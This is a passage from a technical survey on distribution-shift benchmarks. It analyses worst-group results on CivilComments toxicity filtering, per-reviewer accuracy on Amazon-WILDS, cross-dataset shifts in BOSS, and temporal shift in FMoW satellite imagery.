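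Koh and colleagues randomly assigned articles, each with all its comments, to a training set of 269,038 comments, a validation set of 45,180 and a test set of 133,782. The overall mix of comments is therefore about the same in all three. The shift comes from scoring the filter on one group of comments at a time, as if it had to handle only that group.

### Sixteen overlapping groups

In the training data, mentioning an identity goes together with toxicity. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the counts:

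| | Mentions an identity | Mentions none |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90,337 | 148,186 |
| Toxic | 17,784 | 12,731 |
| Share toxic | 16.4% | 7.9% |

The odds that a comment is toxic are therefore about 2.3 times higher if it mentions an identity. A filter that learns this correlation can flag harmless comments, such as this one from the dataset: "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" Suppose a filter would give the same sarcastic question about plumbers a 35% probability of being toxic, which is odds of 0.54. If it treats the identity terms as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by 2.3, they rise to 1.23, or a probability of 55%. With a cut-off of 50%, the filter flags the comment only because it mentions these groups.

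WILDS pairs each of the eight identities with each of the two labels, which gives 16 groups. The bicycle comment belongs to two of them, harmless comments that mention Black people and harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people, so flagging it lowers the accuracy on both. The score is the lowest of the 16 accuracies. Comments that mention no identity make up 60% of the training data but belong to none of the groups, so they don't affect the score.

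Measuring accuracy for the eight groups without splitting each by label would hide important differences. A filter could be 80% accurate on comments about both Muslims and Christians, but make its errors by flagging harmless comments about Muslims and missing toxic comments about Christians. Koh and colleagues would count this as bias, and measuring accuracy separately for harmless and toxic comments reveals it.

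The lowest group accuracy can depend on very few comments. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 test comments, compared with 14,179 for harmless comments that mention women. At an accuracy of 57%, the standard error for 520 comments from sampling alone is about 2.2 points. The WILDS team had already merged rarer identities to reach this size. "Other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist with a catch-all category, and LGBTQ combines five original annotations.

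### The upsampling behind the 2021 gains

ERM, applied to the small pretrained language model DistilBERT, reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group. Its main problem was missing toxicity, and it generally did worse on toxic comments than on harmless ones. The weak group that Koh and colleagues single out is toxic comments about other religions, where ERM's accuracy was 57.4%, although the bicycle example suggests that the worst group would consist of harmless comments. Only 11.3% of the training comments are toxic, so a filter that labels every comment harmless would be right 88.7% of the time.

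The team therefore also trained models by drawing toxic and harmless comments equally often. The table shows all variants, with standard deviations across five runs in brackets. "Label and Black" means four groups, one for each combination of the label and whether the comment mentions Black people.

| Method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) |
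| Resampling | Label | 89.8 (0.4) | 69.2 (0.9) |
| Group DRO | Label | 90.2 (0.3) | 69.1 (1.8) |
| Resampling | Label and Black | 89.2 (0.6) | 66.2 (1.2) |
| CORAL | Label and Black | 88.7 (0.5) | 65.6 (1.3) |
| IRM | Label and Black | 88.8 (0.7) | 66.3 (2.1) |
| Group DRO | Label and Black | 89.9 (0.5) | 70.0 (2.0) |

CORAL and IRM score about ten points higher than ERM, almost entirely because the WILDS versions of both methods draw equally from the four groups, which upsamples the rare ones. Toxic comments that mention Black people make up about 1% of the data but a quarter of the draws. This resampling alone raised worst-group accuracy to 66.2%. Adding IRM's penalty changed it by 0.1 points and adding CORAL's by −0.6, both well within the variation between runs. The search over settings had also picked the weakest penalty available for each method, so the gains are almost no evidence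 about whether matching features or finding invariant classifiers helps.

Resampling by label alone achieves most of Group DRO's gain. It scored 69.2% without using identity annotations in training, compared with 70.0% for Group DRO's best version.

Balancing the labels mostly makes a filter quicker to call a comment toxic. It raises the weight of toxic comments relative to harmless ones by a factor of 238,523/30,515, or about 7.8. For an ideal filter that outputs correct probabilities, this multiplies the odds of toxicity by the same factor. A comment with an original probability $p$ of being toxic then crosses the 50% cut-off if

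$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times 7.8 > 1, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > 0.113$$

Training with ordinary ERM and lowering the cut-off from 50% to 11.3% would give the same decisions. Real networks don't behave exactly like this, but ERM with an adjusted cut-off would be a useful baseline for this dataset. Koh and colleagues mention moving the cut-off as an option for deployed systems, where missed toxicity and false flags may not be equally harmful.

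The identities matter more once the labels are balanced. The next table shows the accuracies of the Group DRO model that used only the labels, alongside the share of each identity's test comments that are toxic.

| Identity mentioned | Test comments | Share toxic | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4,872 | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 7,969 | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
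| LGBTQ | 4,426 | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 6,982 | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 14,295 | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 3,500 | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 16,449 | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 13,361 | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the model flags the harmless ones. It wrongly flags 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people but only 7% of those that mention Christians. For toxic comments, the pattern is roughly the reverse. The model may be treating the identity itself as evidence of toxicity, or harmless comments about race may tend to be closer to the borderline than harmless comments about Christians. Changing only the identity term in each comment would help distinguish these explanations.

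The team chose the "label and Black" groups because harmless comments about Black people had the lowest accuracy among the harmless groups. Accuracy improved slightly on comments about Black people but fell on other groups, such as harmless comments about LGBTQ people. Toxic comments about Christians have the lowest accuracy in the table, and giving extra weight to comments about Black people does not directly help with those. Group DRO with all 512 combinations of the label and the eight identities performed about the same as the simpler versions.

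### Results with and without identity labels in training

Later papers mostly report worst-group accuracies between 67% and 73% for methods that improve on ERM. The table separates methods that need identity labels for the training comments from those that don't. All the methods use identity labels in the validation set to choose their settings.

| Method | Identity labels in training | Liu and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
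|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 57.4 | 61.3 (2.0) | 56.0 |
| LfF | No | 58.8 | – | – |
| CVaR DRO | No | 60.5 | – | – |
| Class subsampling (SUBY) | No | – | 51.2 (3.0) | – |
| Class resampling (RWY) | No | – | 67.5 (0.6) | 69.2 |
| JTT | No | 69.3 | 67.8 (1.6) | – |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9 | 69.9 (1.2) | 70.0 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | – | 71.8 (1.4) | – |
| Group resampling | Yes | – | 72.0 (1.9) | – |
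| Fish | Yes | – | – | 71.1 |
| LISA | Yes | – | – | 72.6 |

The groups used in training differ between columns. Group DRO isn't designed for overlapping groups, so Liu's team trained it on four groups, toxic or harmless comments with or without a mention of any identity, but scored it on all 16. Idrissi's team used the same four groups for Group DRO, while Yao's team treated the eight identities as domains. In the last column, the results for ERM, class resampling and Group DRO match those in WILDS to the decimal and probably come from there, which would make LISA's 2.6-point advantage over Group DRO a comparison between different sets of runs. Group DRO's standard deviation in WILDS is 2.0.

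Identity labels for the training comments seem to add a few points. Switching from ERM to class resampling adds more, 6 points in Idrissi's experiments and 13 in WILDS. Idrissi's gain is smaller partly because the ERM baseline is better. That team used BERT, a larger model than the DistilBERT used in WILDS, and tried 50 combinations of settings for each method.

JTT's good result may also come from class balancing. The worst group in Liu's analysis made up 0.9% of the training data. JTT's error set, the comments that its first model misclassifies, contained 96.9% of this group, and the group made up 7.8% of the error set. The error set was therefore about 11% of the training data (0.9% × 0.969 / 0.078), almost exactly the share of toxic comments. The worst group must also be toxic, since even the smallest harmless group makes up about 2% of the data. Most likely, the first model called nearly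 everything harmless, so its errors were roughly the set of all toxic comments. Upweighting them is much the same as balancing the classes, and in Idrissi's experiments JTT and class resampling scored within 0.3 points of each other. Liu and colleagues also note that simple label balancing does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

Balancing the classes does not remove the correlation between identity mentions and toxicity. With the counts above, 61% of comments that mention an identity would be toxic after class balancing, compared with 40% of the others. Balancing the four coarse groups makes both figures 50%, so a mention no longer predicts the label. This may be why group resampling scored 4.5 points higher than class resampling.

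The results depend on which groups are balanced, though. In the WILDS experiments, resampling by "label and Black" did 3 points worse than resampling by label alone. Half of the draws were then comments about Black people, and the other half included both comments about the other seven identities and all the comments that mention no identity.

Group subsampling matched the best methods in Idrissi's comparison even though it discards 81% of the training data. The smallest of the four coarse groups has 12,731 comments, so balancing the groups leaves about 51,000. Either the task needs little data, or the methods that keep all the comments make poor use of them.

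Class subsampling keeps about 61,000 comments, slightly more than group subsampling, but scored below ERM. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random subsampling can leave out most of a very small group. The small dataset can't be the whole explanation, because group subsampling works despite using fewer comments. The remaining correlation between identity and toxicity can't be the whole explanation either, because class resampling leaves the same correlation. Perhaps the two are harmful mainly in combination, when the training data contains few harmless comments about an identity and most of the comments about it are toxic.

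Using identity labels in training also makes it easier to choose settings. The five best configurations of group resampling scored between 71.4% and 72.0%, while those of class resampling scored between 52.6% and 68.3%. A team that tried only a few settings could easily conclude that class resampling has no effect.

A more recent comparison uses a much simpler model. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, trained linear classifiers on counts of short word sequences in order to compare training objectives without the influence of a language model. ERM scored 89.1% on average but 2.2% on the worst group, so it was barely better than calling every comment harmless. Group DRO reached 77.0% and 45.6%. Their own method, LV-Group, adds a second term to Group DRO's objective:

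$$(1-\varepsilon) \max_g L_g(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_i \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the loss on group $g$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss on comment $i$. The second term is meant to protect against shifts that the groups don't capture. Since a single outlier could dominate this term, the method first removes outlying comments from the training data.

LV-Group scored 82.8% on average and 51.6% on the worst group. Group DRO scored only 45.3% on the worst group with the same filtered data, so the improvement didn't come from removing the outliers. This six-point gap is unlikely to be chance, since each method was run 20 times with standard deviations of about one point or less. But LV-Group's worst-group accuracy is still below the 56.0% that ERM achieved with DistilBERT in 2021, so the choice of model matters at least as much here as the training objective. Whether the extra term would also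 help a pretrained language model is an open question.

### Why reweighting works here

Every test group in CivilComments also occurs in training, so Group DRO can give more weight to toxic comments about Christians when their loss is high. It can't do this for a hospital that is missing from the training data. The articles in the CivilComments test set are also missing from the training data, but they are a random sample of the same kind of article.

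Models also do badly on these groups partly because toxic comments are rare, a problem that reweighting addresses. Koh and colleagues couldn't check this by training only on the worst group, as they did with the police stops, because fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people, too few to train a good model on their own.

The best methods still score 15 to 20 points lower on the worst group than on average. Some of that gap may be due to the training distribution, and some to comments that are harder to classify whatever the training data, so it is unclear how much of it any training method could close.

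### Mentions, authors and annotators

Grouping comments by the identities they mention works even when commenters are anonymous, because it requires only the text. It suits the bicycle example, where the filter reacts to the name of a group. But a filter can also treat people unfairly because of how they write. Koh and colleagues cite research showing that language software performs worse on African-American English than on standard American English in tasks such as parsing and identifying the language. If a Black commenter uses this dialect to write about parking and mentions no identity, the comment belongs to none of the 16 groups. A filter could flag all such comments without changing its worst-group accuracy.

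The identity labels also don't distinguish a toxic comment that attacks Muslims from one that insults a politician and mentions Muslims in passing. The original data include a separate annotation for attacks on an identity, which Koh and colleagues think could help a model learn the difference. The merged categories can also hide failures, because a filter that does badly on comments about Jews may look acceptable if it does well on the rest of "other religions". A filter could also have particular problems with comments that mention several identities, but there are too few of these to measure accuracy reliably.

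The labels also limit scores because people disagree about what is toxic. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic. Most of a random panel of 11 would still call it harmless about 25% of the time. If 1,000 test comments about Black people were like this, around 250 would be labeled harmless by chance. A filter that correctly predicts the majority view would call all 1,000 toxic, and those 250 would count as false flags. That would lower accuracy on the 3,335 comments about Black people that are labeled harmless by more than 7 points, and no debiasing method could fix it without making other errors.

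The best achievable accuracy may be lower for some groups because, as Koh and colleagues point out, annotators may disagree more often about comments on some identities than on others. They suggest taking each group's difficulty into account, so that a method concentrates on groups where it can still improve. This would require estimating the best achievable accuracy for each group, and individual annotators' votes would be more useful for that than the benchmark's majority labels. Annotators can also share a bias, for example if most of them misread a dialect. More votes would then make the wrong label look more certain, and a filter could score well by reproducing that label.

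## Text from new users and new sources (Amazon reviews and BOSS)

CivilComments groups comments by whom they mention, while Amazon-WILDS treats each reviewer as a separate domain. A model has to predict the star ratings (1 to 5) of reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which uses the dataset to study how to detect harmful shifts, lists vocabulary, sentence length and the mix of star ratings as differences between reviewers.

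The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people. The OOD validation and OOD test sets each have 100,050 reviews by 1,334 people, and no reviewer appears in more than one of these three sets. An ID test set has 46,950 other reviews by 626 of the training reviewers. Each person in the evaluation sets contributes exactly 75 reviews. Koh and colleagues kept only people with at least 150 usable reviews, so the results may not carry over to customers who rarely write reviews.

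### The reviewer at the 10th percentile

A model's score is its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Suppose there are ten reviewers, and the model's accuracies for them, in per cent, are

40, 56, 64, 68, 72, 76, 80, 84, 88, 92

The average accuracy is 72%. With ten reviewers, the 10th percentile is the lowest accuracy, so the score is 40%. If a different training method raises the lowest accuracy to 48% and lowers the other nine by 2 points each, the average falls to 71% but the score rises to 48%.

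With ten reviewers, 10th-percentile accuracy is the same as worst-group accuracy. With 1,334, it is roughly the accuracy for the 134th reviewer from the bottom, and it stays the same however badly the model does on the 133 below. This keeps a few very unusual reviewers from determining the result. ERM's accuracy for individual test reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%.

| Method | Familiar reviewers, 10th percentile | Familiar reviewers, average | New reviewers, 10th percentile | New reviewers, average |
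|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.3 | 74.7 | 53.8 | 71.9 |
| Group DRO | 55.8 | 72.5 | 53.3 | 70.0 |
| CORAL | 55.1 | 73.4 | 52.9 | 71.1 |
| IRM | 54.7 | 72.9 | 52.4 | 70.5 |
| Reweighting by star rating | 54.4 | 70.7 | 52.0 | 68.6 |

The differences in the official score (the third column of numbers) are tiny. With 75 reviews per person, accuracy moves in steps of 1.33 points, so 53.3% means 40 correct reviews and 54.7% means 41. ERM's 53.8% matches the average of two runs at 40 and one at 41. Group DRO's 53.3%, with no spread between runs, means 40 in every run, so the two methods differ by one review in one run. IRM is about one review behind ERM. The averages are more informative because they use all 100,050 reviews, and on them every alternative scores 0.8 to 3.3 points below ERM.

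Balancing the classes produced most of the gains on CivilComments, but it does worse than every other method here. The unequal numbers of one-star and five-star reviews evidently don't explain why some reviewers' ratings are harder to predict.

### How much of the gap is chance

ERM's 10th percentile is 18.1 points below its average for new reviewers. Part of this gap is chance variation from small samples. Koh and colleagues calculate that with 75 reviews per person, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, or 6.5 points below the average.

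It is tempting to subtract and conclude that chance explains about a third of the gap, but independent sources of spread don't add up that way. Their variances do. If accuracies roughly follow a normal distribution, the 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the observed standard deviation is 18.1/1.28, or about 14.1 points. Chance contributes about 5. The spread that remains is

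$$\sqrt{14.1^2 - 5^2} \approx 13.2$$

which corresponds to a gap of about 17 points. With thousands of reviews per person, the gap would probably shrink by only a point or so.

Most of the gap between average and 10th percentile accuracy has little to do with the reviewers being new, since it is already 17.4 points for reviewers seen in training. Moving to new reviewers lowers accuracy by 2.8 points on average and 3.5 at the 10th percentile, so a method that removed this loss would still leave a wide spread between individuals. The cause of that spread is unclear. Some people may write reviews that reveal little about their ratings, but each person has too few reviews to test this by training a separate model.

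### Why the domain labels help so little

Amazon-WILDS gives methods that compare domains 1,252 training domains, one per reviewer, but as in the molecule dataset, each domain is too small to reveal much about how they differ. Each reviewer has only 196 training reviews on average, while CORAL has to match 295,296 distinct variances and covariances of the 768 features that DistilBERT produces for a review. Each training batch contains just eight reviews. Group DRO has to track losses for all 1,252 reviewers and is then tested on different reviewers.

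Concept shift between reviewers is probably a bigger obstacle, because people use the same words for different ratings. Suppose many reviewers write "does the job", and 60% of them give five stars while the stricter 40% give three. A model that sees only these words does best by predicting five stars, which is right 60% of the time but wrong for every strict reviewer. Giving the strict reviewers more weight can change the prediction to three stars, but then it is wrong for the others. IRM would have to discard such phrases, along with the information they carry.

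*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) adds 20 other reviews by the same person to the input, without their star ratings, on the idea that writing style gives a clue to rating habits. This raised both the average and the 10th-percentile accuracy compared with ordinary ERM on the pooled reviews. The method can't help with someone's first review because it needs other reviews by the same person.

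Another response is to let the model give more than one answer. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, train a model that outputs a set of ratings, such as "three or five stars". A set of all five ratings would always be right and always useless, so they minimize the average size of the set under a constraint:

$$\min_h \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h(x_i)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_e\left[\,y \notin h(X) \mid Y = y\,\right] \le 0.1$$

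for every training reviewer $e$ and every rating $y$. In words, the set may miss at most 10% of a person's five-star reviews, at most 10% of their four-star reviews, and so on. They report that the method covers the correct labels more reliably in new domains than plain ERM does, with smaller sets than a simpler method that calibrates thresholds for each training domain.

Their Amazon data are easier than the official data, however, because they dropped every combination of reviewer and rating with fewer than 100 reviews. If someone had written 300 five-star and 60 four-star reviews, only the five-star ones would remain, and a model could no longer confuse them with four-star reviews by the same person.

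### Review shifts with small effects

Koh and colleagues tried other ways of splitting the reviews before choosing to split them by reviewer. For these other splits, they often had enough data to train a second model on the test domains and so measure the shift directly. None of the ten WILDS datasets allows this.

The passage of time had very little effect on accuracy on Amazon reviews. A model trained on a million reviews from 2000 to 2013 reached 76.0% accuracy on reviews from 2014 to 2018, slightly above its accuracy on the training years. A model trained on the later years was at most 1.1 points better. On Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, the largest loss in any year was about three points.

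Results across product categories were more uneven. A model trained on reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics scored 75.4% on new reviews in those categories. On 23 unfamiliar categories, its scores ranged from 69.4% for luxury beauty products to 91.2% for gift cards, and 18 of the 23 were above 75.4%. Some categories are much harder than others, so the raw scores are almost useless for measuring the effect of the shift. Comparison with models trained on the target category is more useful, and showed a loss of 7.8 points for clothing, 2.0 for pet supplies, and less or none elsewhere. Some of these comparison models had much less training data, so the true losses may be larger.

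With the total number of reviews held constant, training on four categories beat training on books alone in 20 of the 23 new categories, usually by one to three points. This gain from more varied training data is small, but more consistent than any gain the debiasing methods achieved on Amazon-WILDS.

The team also tested new reviewers on Yelp, who were no harder to classify than familiar ones. ERM scored 71.5% on average and 56.0% at the 10th percentile, where chance alone would give 60.1%. That difference amounts to one review, since each person had 25 test reviews. Correcting for chance as above leaves a gap of 10 or 11 points between the average and the 10th percentile, compared with 17 on Amazon, but the estimate is very rough because a single review changes a person's accuracy by 4 points.

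### From one dataset to another

All of these splits use reviews from the same website, with the same star scale. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead tests models on text from different sources. Its benchmark suite, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one dataset for training and three others for testing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a similar suite, *GLUE-X*, with 13 out-of-distribution datasets for eight tasks. Yuan's team criticizes GLUE-X for choosing datasets mainly by popularity.

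BOSS chose its datasets by explicit rules. The training dataset should be large and varied. The test datasets should come from different sources, have low similarity in meaning to the training text, and cause a large drop in performance. For toxicity, BOSS used Civil Comments for training because it was by far the largest candidate, and rejected two datasets as too similar to Civil Comments. Two of the remaining candidates came from Twitter, so BOSS kept only Implicit Hate, which has subtler hate speech. BOSS also rejected posts from a white supremacist forum, because a model trained on Civil Comments still classified 80% of them correctly.

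That left Implicit Hate, a synthetic dataset called ToxiGen, and AdvCivil, which the team made by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments. So not every BOSS test set is a natural new source. Like the WILDS datasets, the BOSS test sets were chosen for their large performance drops, so they don't measure how much performance drops in a typical change of source.

The table compares an ordinary fine-tuned model (T5, or DeBERTa for names) with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model whose prompt included a few examples from the training dataset. Each test score is an average over the three test datasets.

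| Task | Training dataset | Test datasets | Fine-tuned, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | text-davinci-003, ID | text-davinci-003, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval, SST | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | 87.2 | 63.4 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Whether one text follows from another | MultiNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
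| Finding and classifying names | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | SQuAD | AdvQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned models lose between 24 and 44 points. On ANLI, which has three possible answers, the model scored 36.2%, barely better than guessing.

Yuan and colleagues then tried five methods for making models more robust. The next table shows the number of test datasets on which each method beat ordinary fine-tuning, and the average change in score across all the test datasets that method applies to.

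| Method | What it does in training | Improved on | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Adds small worst-case changes to the words' internal representations | 9 of 15 | +0.9 |
| Label smoothing | Aims for slightly less than full confidence | 7 of 15 | −0.2 |
| Focal loss | Gives less weight to examples the model already gets right | 8 of 15 | −0.4 |
| EDA | Replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes words | 2 of 9 | −1.3 |
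| Ensemble | Combines the model with another that captures known biases | 1 of 9 | −10.5 |

FreeLB's largest gain, 6.1 points, is on AdvCivil. That dataset contains artificially altered text, which is closer to the altered examples FreeLB trains on than text from a new source is. Without AdvCivil, FreeLB's average gain is about half a point. EDA gains even more, 9.2 points, on ContractNLI, a set of legal documents, but probably by accident. Its score there, 46.25%, is almost the same as that of two models with no training on the task. Both scored exactly 46.29%, apparently by giving the same answer every time.

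The BOSS results don't cover CORAL, IRM or Group DRO. BOSS provides only one training source per task, so these methods would have no other source to compare it with.

*SAFT* (2024) later reported better OOD results than conventional fine-tuning on all five tasks, using a method that updates only a small part of a pretrained model's parameters. This fits the idea that fine-tuning on one source overwrites useful general knowledge. But the main comparison gives the best OOD performance, and the method also requires choosing how many parameters to update. If the test datasets were used to make that choice, the reported gain is somewhat overstated.

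### When the labelling rule changes too

A new dataset often has new annotators and labeling instructions. A model's performance may then drop because the criteria for labels have changed, even if the model interprets the text correctly.

Sentiment is the clearest case in BOSS of a label whose meaning changes between datasets. Yuan and colleagues kept Amazon reviews with one, three and five stars and labelled them negative, neutral and positive. SST consists of sentences from film reviews that annotators rated on a continuous scale, which the team divided into five equal bins, keeping the lowest, middle and highest. SemEval consists of tweets labelled by annotators. A three-star review typically mixes praise and complaints, while a neutral tweet may only announce when a match starts. Training on the reviews doesn't teach a model to label such a tweet neutral, which may be part of why accuracy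 falls from 90.9% on Amazon to 49.9% on SemEval.

The toxicity datasets differ in a similar way. Civil Comments counts a comment as toxic if its toxicity score is at least 0.5, and an insult to a politician may well meet that threshold. Implicit Hate labels only hate, whether implicit or explicit, so the same insult could count as harmless there. For the task of recognizing names, the team had to convert labels between datasets, for example by changing WNUT's "corporation" and "group" to "organization". The label lists then match, but annotators may still have applied the labels differently.

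If different labelling rules were the main problem, showing a language model examples from the test dataset's own training data should help. In question answering, it did. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 50.4 on NewsQA with examples from SQuAD and 56.6 with examples from NewsQA, possibly because the NewsQA examples show how long an answer should be. On SemEval, the same change raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score by only 1.5 points and lowered text-davinci-003's by 3.7. Different labelling rules could still be a cause, since a few tweets may not be enough to show where neutral ends and positive or negative begins.

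The label frequencies can also change between datasets. T0-3B, a small language model, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B scored 89.7% and 20.2%. The two models' scores on each dataset add up to about 100%, as we would expect if T0-3B had labeled nearly every comment toxic and LLaMA-7B nearly every comment harmless. If so, about 10% of the Civil Comments test set is toxic, compared with about 80% of AdvCivil. Yuan's team found that models with higher accuracy on Civil Comments tended to do worse on AdvCivil, and suggests that these models relied more on spurious correlations. A simpler possible explanation is that models less likely to label comments toxic score higher on Civil Comments and lower on AdvCivil.

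Unfamiliar language, different label frequencies and a different definition of the task can therefore all contribute to a performance drop on BOSS. No debiasing method can infer an unseen labelling rule from the training data. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite each test input and leaves the original classifier unchanged, so it has the same limit. Rewriting a tweet in the style of a product review might make it more familiar to the classifier, but the tweet's label would still follow the tweet annotators' rule.

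### Language models and newer text benchmarks

In the comparison above, text-davinci-003 did worse than the fine-tuned models on every training dataset but better on the test datasets for four of the five tasks. Its lead was largest in sentiment, at 16 points. Some of this may be because it hadn't adapted to the three-star meaning of neutral. Its lead in toxicity was about five points, or nearly nine with a second set of baseline scores from Yuan and colleagues.

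It is doubtful that BOSS measures distribution shift for large language models, because they train on enormous amounts of public text that may include the test datasets. A high score could partly reflect memorization. Yuan's team considers time the only shift one can be sure of, and only for data that appeared after the model's training data ended. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists BOSS among the main OOD benchmarks for these models.

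Some newer test suites create unfamiliar text artificially. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, includes 9,592 sentences based on SST-2, a sentiment dataset. Some have individual words replaced ("do" becomes "doth"), and others are paraphrased in a different style. These changes are meant to preserve the sentiment label, which avoids the labelling problem, but few real users write like this.

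*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. It divides the English prompts by time, user group and region to form 192 pairs of ID and OOD data. Each pair also has training data from the same period, group or region as the test prompts, so researchers can compare a model trained on that data with one trained on data from a different period, group or region. Amazon-WILDS couldn't support this comparison for its most difficult reviewers.

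The labelling problem still partly affects the benchmark. Each training example pairs a prompt with the response a chatbot gave at the time, and WildChat contains responses from several OpenAI models. If a later period has more responses from a newer model, both the prompts and the standard for a good answer change.

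## Training on the past and testing on the future (FMoW and Wild-Time)

The passage of time barely affected models that rate Amazon and Yelp reviews. Satellite images are a harder case because cities grow and landscapes change, and people mostly need these models for recent images. FMoW-WILDS, named after the Functional Map of the World dataset, tests whether a model trained on old images can classify new ones. The model has to choose among 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping mall or road bridge. The training images date from 2002 to 2012, the validation images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 and 2017. The score is the model's accuracy in the region where it does worst, out of five: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania.

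In the WILDS baselines, ERM scored 32.3% on FMoW, compared with 48.6% when some of the training images came from the test period. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all did slightly worse than ERM.

WILDS found that the gap in performance between regions appears only in the later years. On new images from the training years, ERM does about equally well in every region. So models' poor performance on Africa doesn't seem to come only from its having far fewer images than the Americas.

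This helps explain why reweighting doesn't work. If all five regions have the same training loss, Group DRO leaves each region's weight at 0.2. Using years as groups may not help either, because the hardest of the old years need not resemble 2017. The training data probably contain little evidence of which region the model will do poorly on later.

### Newer work on FMoW

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues take a different approach from IRM in *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026). Instead of looking for one classifier that suits every domain, LADDER accepts that the relation between features and labels may differ between domains and trains a separate classifier for each. A second network extracts what the paper calls style, meaning features that identify the domain. Given a set of unlabelled images from a new domain, LADDER measures the distance $d_e$ between their styles and those of each training domain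 $e$. It then weights the classifiers of the $K$ nearest domains by

$$w_e = \frac{e^{-d_e/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over those $K$ domains and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. With $\tau = 1$ and three domains at distances of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The final prediction comes from the weighted average of the classifiers' outputs, and no part of the model is retrained.

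Jiang and colleagues report gains in overall and group-averaged accuracy on FMoW, but the WILDS score depends on the worst region, where accuracy can stay the same while the group average rises. Their theory also assumes that the new domain is drawn independently from the same space of domains as the old ones. This is reasonable for a new wildlife camera, but less so for a new year. If satellite images change steadily in one direction, images from 2017 will differ from those of every training year, and the method can at best rely on the most recent of those years.

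Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs Labels?*, use metadata to adapt a large pretrained network. Their method, FINO, starts from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, and continues its training on satellite images without any land-use labels. Besides the usual self-supervised objective, it encourages features that reveal an image's subregion and discourages features that reveal its year. For metadata with separate categories, such as subregions, FINO keeps a prototype of each category, which is a running average of the features of its images. It then adds the loss

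$$-\log \frac{\exp(\langle \phi(x), p_m \rangle / \tau)}{\sum_n \exp(\langle \phi(x), p_n \rangle / \tau)}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ denotes the image's features, $p_m$ the prototype of its subregion, and the angle brackets their similarity. The loss is low when the features are closer to $p_m$ than to the other prototypes. To discourage the network from encoding the year, FINO reverses the gradient of the corresponding loss for the year before it reaches the network. After this stage the network stays fixed, and a small classifier learns the land-use categories from labelled images.

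The table gives worst-group accuracy on FMoW. Every row uses a network of the same size.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch with labels | 24.3 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned with labels | 40.5 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned with CORAL | 45.9 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned with DANN | 46.2 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned with Group DRO | 46.4 |
| DINOv3, fixed, with a small classifier | 45.0 |
| DINOv3, adapted without labels or metadata | 48.4 |
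| The same, with all 13 kinds of metadata encouraged | 48.4 |
| FINO | 53.3 |

Group DRO, CORAL and DANN now beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than five points, which none of the WILDS baselines did in 2021, but they barely beat the fixed DINOv3 network. Fine-tuning on old labelled images seems to damage useful features DINOv3 already had, and these methods may mainly limit that damage. CORAL and DANN also had access to unlabelled test images.

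FINO beats adaptation without metadata by 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8 over five runs. Encouraging every kind of metadata gave no improvement, so the gain depends on choosing which kinds to encourage and which to suppress. Gardès and colleagues made that choice using prior knowledge and worst-group accuracy on the OOD validation set, so it still requires some labelled images from later years. The starting network matters even more. FINO reached only 36.8% when it started from SigLIP2, a network pretrained on images and text.

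### The six tasks of Wild-Time

FMoW-WILDS combines a shift in time with differences between regions. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) covers only shifts over time. It has five datasets and six tasks, because one set of hospital records provides two tasks. Huaxiu Yao, who co-led *Wild-Time*, also led the work on LISA.

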